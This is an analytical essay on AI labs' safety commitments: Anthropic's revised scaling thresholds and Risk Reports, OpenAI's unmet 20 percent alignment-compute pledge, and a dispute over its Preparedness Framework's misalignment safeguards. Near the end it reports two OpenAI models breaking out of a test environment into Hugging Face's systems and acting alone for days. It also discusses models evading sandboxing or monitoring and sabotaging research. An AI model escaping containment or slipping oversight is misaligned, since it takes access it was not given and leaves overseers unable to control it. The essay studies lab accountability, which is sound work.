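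Another criticism is that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as fixed. Williams and Freund argue that if safety requires every company to act together, Anthropic should push harder for binding rules, and that its efforts in early 2026 fell short of what its own reasoning required. The company has since moved in this direction. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

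Williams and Freund initially opposed Version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But they already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer dropping the promise openly to keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and then invoking the escape clause. Theirs is the most persuasive judgement of the revision itself, but it does not excuse the earlier versions, which promised in the introduction not to train or deploy unsafe models and put the escape clause in a footnote.

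### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic kept revising the policy after Version 3.0. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, listed Version 3.4, from July 2026, as current. Some of the changes strengthened outside checks. Since April, the Trust has been able to order an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to say so when it redacts a public report.

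Other changes weakened checks inside the company. Under Version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the unredacted reports, and "separate internal reviewers" would comment on the drafts. By Version 3.4, Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and said only that it would seek internal feedback. Anthropic reasonably wanted to restrict very sensitive information as its workforce grew. But under Version 3.0 it had relied on many employees to object if the company redacted too much from the public reports, and fewer people can now do that.

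The clearest test for normalization is to follow one threshold from the policy's first version to its last. The table does this for Anthropic's threshold on a model's ability to work alone and to speed up AI research.

| Date | Threshold | Main consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Early signs that a model could copy itself and operate alone | ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | The same abilities become a "checkpoint"; a new threshold covers significant help with AI development | At the checkpoint, more tests and faster preparation |
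| March 2025 | Two levels: doing a junior researcher's job (AI R&D-4), and dramatically speeding up AI progress (AI R&D-5) | For the first, ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of misaligned models; for the second, at least ASL-4 security |
| February 2026 | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | External review if the public report is heavily redacted; delay only in the two situations above |
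| July 2026 | Doubling the pace of progress, observed or expected, in a way likely to lead to further acceleration; or replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost | As in February |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In October 2024, for example, it said it no longer believed that the abilities in the first row called for ASL-3. But it repeatedly raised the threshold as models improved, and it made the consequences of reaching it lighter. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the AI R&D-4 threshold from the policy.

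The whole sequence resembles normalization more than any single revision does. Each row differs from the one before it by an adjustment with a technical reason, but the first and last rows describe very different policies. When Version 3.0 appeared, Chris Painter of METR raised a related concern that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

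The comparison with NASA is imperfect because engineers there accepted damage under a rule that stayed the same, whereas Anthropic rewrote its rule in public. Anthropic also kept some of the substance of what it removed. When it could no longer confidently rule out AI R&D-4, it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, much as the old threshold would have required. The July wording is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic can now cross the threshold based on progress it expects but hasn't yet seen.

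### What outside reviewers found in the Risk Reports

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to amend the public version in response. Anthropic had given METR non-public material and let it publish an unfavourable verdict, which a company trying to protect a gap between policy and practice would avoid.

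The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), lists the policy changes since the first and devotes a section to the limitations of its argument about misalignment. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses to filter out misuse. The gap was not a case of normalization or decoupling, since nobody had knowingly accepted it, and its disclosure suggests that the reports can reveal bad news.

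Zvi Mowshowitz was less satisfied in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He found several places where the authors conceded his objections but still reached the same conclusions. He also noted that the Trust had not used its new power to order an external review.

METR still reviewed part of the report, in a wider study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

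In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

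METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The arithmetic behind the public statement was defensible, but the statement was misleading as a summary because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

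Vaughan described something similar at NASA, where doubts in long technical documents shrank as the documents moved up the hierarchy. Here the doubts appeared in the private report but not the public one. Outsiders still cannot check most of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information from other developers.

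Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card statement is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

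The distinction could matter because, in Version 3.4, the promises about external review and delay apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold through expected progress, it can still argue that no existing model is highly capable. The delay promises also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the company has to decide what counts as imminent.

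### Whether the pause commitment distorted the tests

These events partly test Karnofsky's central argument. If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's assessments, its assessments should have become more candid once the threat was gone.

The November announcement supports him. Williams and Freund note that the threshold in Version 3.0 matches how Anthropic had already interpreted AI R&D-5. Under the 2025 policy, the same finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time. Anthropic probably would not have announced so readily that it had crossed the threshold if that had obliged it to stop.

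But the August report counts against him. Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment almost six months earlier, yet it still gave the public a more reassuring account than its private one. Crossing a threshold can embarrass a company or alarm its investors and regulators even if its own policy requires little. Anthropic may also have had other reasons for being more candid later. METR had already published its findings when Anthropic made the announcement, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks legal action.

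Karnofsky is surely right that a severe penalty puts pressure on whoever decides whether it applies. If a factory had to close for a year whenever its own inspector reported a gas leak, the inspector would be under pressure to find none. Abolishing the closure would relieve that pressure, but so would using an outside inspector or shortening the closure for smaller leaks. Version 3.0 removed most of the penalty and left the decision with Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. METR's work shows that outsiders can make such assessments if the company gives them enough access.

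A safety policy that distorts measurement is worse than no policy if it hides dangers that people would otherwise have acted on and doesn't provide enough protection to make up for it. The old policy was not worse than none at ASL-3. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards without firm evidence that Opus 4 needed them, and Karnofsky himself credits the policy with jailbreak protections that the company would not otherwise have built. Meeting the requirement was difficult but feasible, and staff chose caution when they were unsure.

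His argument is stronger for the higher levels. The safeguards had barely been written down, the penalty was enormous, and the people who would decide whether it applied also ran the company. Under those conditions, a promise to pause could easily have produced neither a pause nor an honest measurement. The case for dropping the promise at those levels is therefore reasonable, but it depends on somebody acting on the more candid reports that were supposed to replace it.

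## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to alignment research

Anthropic's pause commitment would have burdened the company only if a model became dangerous, but OpenAI's pledge required action almost at once. In July 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, to research on keeping future AI systems under human control. Less than a year later it disbanded the team it had created for this work. People familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that share.

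### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. It expected existing methods of controlling models to fail at that point, because they rely on people being able to judge what a model does. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years by building an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

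OpenAI first said it was dedicating 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, then repeated the figure later in the announcement and added "over the next four years". The words "to date" base the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the later wording lets the company spread that amount over four years. OpenAI also expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used elsewhere in the company might count.

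Few readers took in these details. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", an amount that would grow with the company. The South China Morning Post described the four years as the period for securing the compute instead of using it. The promise sounded large on any of these readings. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, later called it "not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power".

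Leike seems to have believed in the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and most of his previous team joined the new one. The announcement also advertised jobs, so a generous figure was useful to OpenAI as soon as it appeared. We can't infer from Leike's good faith what the executives who controlled the chips intended.

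### The refused requests

Most of what outsiders know about the team's compute comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on accounts from about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. According to these sources, the team's regular allocation was far below 20 percent, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

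The team still produced some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

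The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from critics. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. People close to the team would know firsthand that executives had refused its requests, but they might know less about OpenAI's total compute, which they would need to calculate a percentage. Tech Brew repeats the New Yorker's lower and more precise figure for the team's share, around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. No public document confirms either account.

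### The departures and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X. Gizmodo (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time and had reached a breaking point that week. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. Goldman (2024), in Fortune, quotes him telling the staff who stayed that they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed.

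Leike provided the best evidence from a named person, and he was more cautious than the unnamed sources. He wrote that the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute and that its research was getting harder to do. His statement supports the claim that the team was short of compute, but it does not show how far OpenAI fell below 20 percent.

That same day OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed as a separate group. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganization started before the two leaders' departures became public and may have contributed to them. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the research on long-term risks.

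Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in reply and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each new model. Kahn describes them as wanting to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make later ones safe. This is a defensible approach to safety research, and OpenAI may have come to it through experience, but the 2023 pledge was for research on systems that did not yet exist. In the passages Kahn quotes, Altman and Brockman neither claimed to have kept the pledge nor withdrew it.

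### Why nobody can easily prove a breach

Kahn's sources agree that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Whether this broke the promise depends on how OpenAI meant to calculate the figure, and one source said OpenAI never told the team. The promise might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the last year.

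The table applies these readings to an invented company that starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total every year. The last row shows what many readers thought OpenAI had promised. Percentages are shares of the company's total compute for the given year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
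| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) |
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) |

In the first row, the company keeps its promise exactly as written, yet by the third year alignment research has only a ninth of its original share of compute. The smaller share matters because the Superalignment team was supposed to learn how to control the most capable systems, and research on larger models takes more compute. It wouldn't matter for experiments on models of a fixed size, because 20 units can run the same experiments in any year.

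Under the reading in the third row, nobody could prove a breach until the four years end in July 2027. Even the New Yorker's figure is not conclusive. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, and the total had tripled since the announcement, then 2 percent of 300 units is 6 units, slightly more than the second row requires. The pledge was worded loosely enough to allow this defence, but it would be a weak one, because nobody who heard Leike praise the size of the commitment would have expected the team to have to plead for chips.

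A promise of resources is easy to make because nobody has to give anything up at the time. The chips had to come out of later quarterly budgets, when product teams could point to customers who were already waiting. OpenAI published no schedule for the compute, named nobody responsible for delivering it and offered no public measure of progress. To check the pledge, an outsider would need OpenAI's total compute for July 2023, a running count of what alignment research had used, and a rule for what counted as alignment research. OpenAI gave only part of that rule in its announcement, by describing the new work as additional to existing efforts to make current models safer.

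OpenAI has since adopted a safety measure whose share of compute is harder to cut. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, reports that the company now monitors its riskiest work with a system that adds about 20 percent to the compute that work uses. At that rate, 100 units of covered work need 20 units of monitoring, and 900 units need 180, so the compute for safety grows with the work without a separate budget decision. However, OpenAI can still reduce it by monitoring less work, and monitoring today's models does not replace research on later ones.

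### What became of OpenAI's other safety teams

Schulman soon left, and by August 2024 he was working at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). That month Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as a person, had left. The figure is the estimate of one former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders.

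At the end of 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. The company offered team members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left.

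Campbell testified under oath and under her own name, so her account is better evidence than an anonymous one. But Musk's lawyers called her to support their case that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The newspaper also reports her as saying that the Superalignment team ended in late 2024, several months after OpenAI had confirmed its end.

In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved its seven members to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

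In July 2026 OpenAI placed all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the restructuring. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the restructuring as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

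A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. In both, separate senior staff are responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

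OpenAI's case for integration has some merit, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may hear about problems earlier and get access to the same chips. Large companies also reorganize often, so a list of closed safety teams proves little unless we know how often OpenAI closed other teams. But integration makes a promise of resources even harder to check, since outsiders can no longer tell which work counts as safety. It also leaves fewer people whose job is to demand what the company promised. In the government agency Tilcsik studied, practice moved towards the official policy as people who believed in it gained influence, whereas several such people left OpenAI.

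### Decoupling or product demand

The pledge is a good example of decoupling. OpenAI gained credibility and recruits from a public promise that outsiders could not inspect, while executives decided in private budget meetings how much compute the team got. As with the share buybacks, the people most committed to the promise did not control the resources needed to keep it. The nonprofit board might have monitored the pledge, but Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified in the Musk case about growing doubts that the board had meaningful oversight of the company's commercial arm.

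A simpler explanation is that executives had too few chips each quarter, and each time they chose a product that customers wanted now over an alignment experiment that might be useful only years later. The pledge could have failed this way without anyone caring about appearances. Two pieces of evidence fit this explanation: Fortune (2024) described the costs of developing advanced AI as prohibitive when it reported the departures, and Campbell testified about the shift towards products.

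If product demand alone explained the shortfall, other long-term research at OpenAI should have lost compute in the same quarters, but no public evidence shows whether it did. We would also expect executives to have known how far behind the pledge they were, even if they thought the delay was justified. But the team reportedly never learned how OpenAI would count the 20 percent, which suggests that nobody was tracking it. This fits decoupling better, in which organizations avoid measurements that would expose a gap between what they promise and what they do.

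The timing also slightly favours decoupling. Five sources said the shortage worsened after Altman returned and Sutskever lost his influence, and Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more powerful chief executives completed less of their buybacks. But demand for OpenAI's products could have risen over the same months, and one source's statement that the problem had always existed weakens the link to the boardroom conflict.

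Product demand probably explains most of the individual refusals. Decoupling better explains how the refusals could accumulate while the pledge stayed in place, without anyone having to decide to abandon it. If OpenAI had published the team's share of compute every quarter, its executives would have had to justify each refusal in light of the pledge or openly revise the pledge, as Anthropic later did with its pause commitment.

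## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: disputes over what the text requires

OpenAI's compute pledge was a few sentences long and gave outsiders no way to calculate the 20 percent. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, runs to 21 pages and is much more exact. Even so, in February 2026 OpenAI and its critics interpreted one line of it in opposite ways, and OpenAI had already released a model based on its own interpretation.

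### How the framework works

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold.

| Category | High | Safeguards at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
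| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; protection against misuse for outside release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
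| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has written down those safeguards, even if it hasn't implemented them, although other passages also require sufficient safeguards during development.

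Protection against misuse guards against people, such as hackers who want a model's help, while protection against misalignment guards against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or works against their intentions. Only the cybersecurity row requires protection against misalignment for internal use, because a model that is good at hacking might be able to disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

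Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could happen and how well the protections work. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster", since leaders may decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

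### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and labelled it a beta. It had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. In Version 2, OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on models with safeguards in place, a method it called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately. The change looks like real learning, because a model that refuses a tester's direct question may still answer a determined attacker.

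OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the levels could be called non-functional, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous each model was.

The revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI explained that such risks mostly need solutions across society and do not fit its definition of severe harm. This explanation is consistent, but it relies on a definition that OpenAI wrote itself. OpenAI said it would address these risks through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

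In a less noticed change, OpenAI split up "model autonomy," which the first version had tracked as one category. It kept only AI self-improvement on the tracked list and moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction, to the research categories. For research categories, OpenAI promised to develop rigorous tests but set no thresholds.

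Finally, OpenAI added an escape clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that category. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly.

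These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's clause at the time, which applied as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold. But if a rival does almost nothing, OpenAI could do very little and still be more protective. One more careless company also adds less to the overall risk as the industry becomes more careless. The Safety Advisory Group can also consider rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the conditions in OpenAI's clause do not apply to that judgement.

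### Testing in days instead of months

A few days before OpenAI published Version 2, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

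OpenAI gives a similar reason in Version 2, saying that it could now improve its models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Slower work, such as expert attacks on a model or laboratory studies, takes place when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. Automation can save a lot of time on questions that testers already know to ask, but it is less useful for finding the kind of danger that took two months to appear in GPT-4.

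The framework sets no minimum time for testing, so testing for only a few days would not breach it. The report is also not enough to establish normalization of deviance, which would require each cut in testing time to have served as a precedent for the next.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse, but had done so only in a limited way. Version 2 made this training depend on how much access people would have to the model, and gave a release of the weights as its example. This change brought the policy closer to what OpenAI was already doing.

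### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed line

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one test it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while the previous Codex model completed 8. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the framework's High level of cybersecurity capability, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

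That was the first time a model had activated the cybersecurity safeguards, which include the line on misalignment. Four passages of the framework are relevant to what that line requires.

| Passage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with examples in Appendix C.2 |
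| The risk described beside those safeguards | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| The entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" |
| Appendix C.2 | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence |

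OpenAI said in the system card that it had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring "does not protect against harm or prevent the subversion of other safeguards" well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. It thought the results suggested the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

OpenAI then added in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could lead readers to think every model with a High cybersecurity rating needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

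The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did too.

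The second row best supports OpenAI's position. The framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and the risk listed beside this safeguard arises only in conjunction with long-range autonomy. A reader could reasonably conclude that the safeguard is also required only in conjunction with long-range autonomy.

The critics can point out that the safeguard itself has no condition attached. The third row is also a problem for OpenAI, because a model with long-range autonomy and any High rating already needs a misalignment report. If the cybersecurity line applied only to autonomous models, it would add little beyond naming a standard and a setting. The appendix is a bigger problem because it lists a lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement, which OpenAI would hardly need to do if a lack of autonomy exempted a model. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is only illustrative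 and covers all the tracked categories.

In April 2025, before there was a release to dispute, an outside reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, interpreted the line much as the critics later did. His summary of the new text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, though he qualified this with "probably".

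### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

On OpenAI's reading, what the framework required depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone for long periods. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI used substitute tests because it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy directly.

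The system card contains evidence on both sides. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular gave it a set of attacks that required planning over many stages, and it solved none of them. OpenAI's definition is also demanding. It covers a complete attack, including tricking people where necessary, so a model can work on software for hours without meeting it.

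OpenAI's judgement was therefore plausible but unproven, and Mowshowitz argues that this was not enough. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out, and he thinks it should have treated autonomy the same way. The framework does not clearly require this for a research category, but it is hard to see why OpenAI should be cautious about one half of the condition and not the other.

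The two readings also differ on the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked autonomy before using it widely without other protections, while on OpenAI's, the safeguards could wait until someone found evidence of autonomy. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar reversal on the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

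### Why reinterpretation is harder to prove than a breach

When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, anyone with the dates could see that it had missed its deadline. By contrast, whether OpenAI broke a promise by releasing Codex depends on whether the critics or OpenAI are right about the meaning of one sentence in the Preparedness Framework. If the critics are right, OpenAI's own description of its monitoring comes close to proving a breach.

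OpenAI was the first to decide which reading was correct, and the stricter one would have delayed its own model. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. Under that kind of pressure, people can convince themselves of a convenient reading without being dishonest. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly, but OpenAI drafted the framework and resolved the ambiguity in its own favor.

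No outside body decides such a question before a release. California's transparency law lets the state seek penalties afterwards. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's leaders can amend the framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and Calvin criticized them for not adding the words about autonomy before the release. An amendment would have let outsiders compare the old rule with the new one. By reinterpreting the rule instead, OpenAI kept the stricter-sounding text while doing what the amendment would have allowed. It also avoided the escape clause, which would have required evidence about a rival and a public announcement that it was lowering its safeguards.

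To its credit, OpenAI disclosed all this on the day of the release. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, concedes that the law in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

### The Hugging Face breach and the next version

The question of autonomy came back in July 2026, when OpenAI said that two models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger model that was not yet public. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

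This meant that OpenAI's February defence no longer applied to its newer models, although it did not prove that OpenAI had been wrong about the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, so if it also had long-range autonomy, even OpenAI's reading of the framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold, which would have meant halting development. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this but saw room for dispute, because one version of the threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". The other version omits that phrase and requires a model to devise a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the threshold, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was conducting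 a review.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind.

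Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, in which OpenAI had said it expected to update the text before any model became Critical. That text also still lacked the clarification OpenAI had promised in February.

### Which explanation fits

Decoupling best explains why the safeguards were not ready. In April 2025 OpenAI committed to developing rigorous tests of long-range autonomy, and ten months later it had no robust test. Outsiders could not easily see that the test was missing, and its absence made little difference to any release until a model was rated High in cybersecurity.

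OpenAI's safeguards against misuse came under the same framework and concerned the same model, but they were much more developed than its protections against misalignment inside the company. OpenAI describes months of effort on the misuse safeguards. Expert testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of them, and British government testers also examined them. Outsiders had far less opportunity to inspect the misalignment protections. Decoupling predicts this difference. OpenAI's own explanation is that it considered misuse the more immediate danger. That was a reasonable priority in February, but it does not explain why the framework required something the company was not prepared to do.

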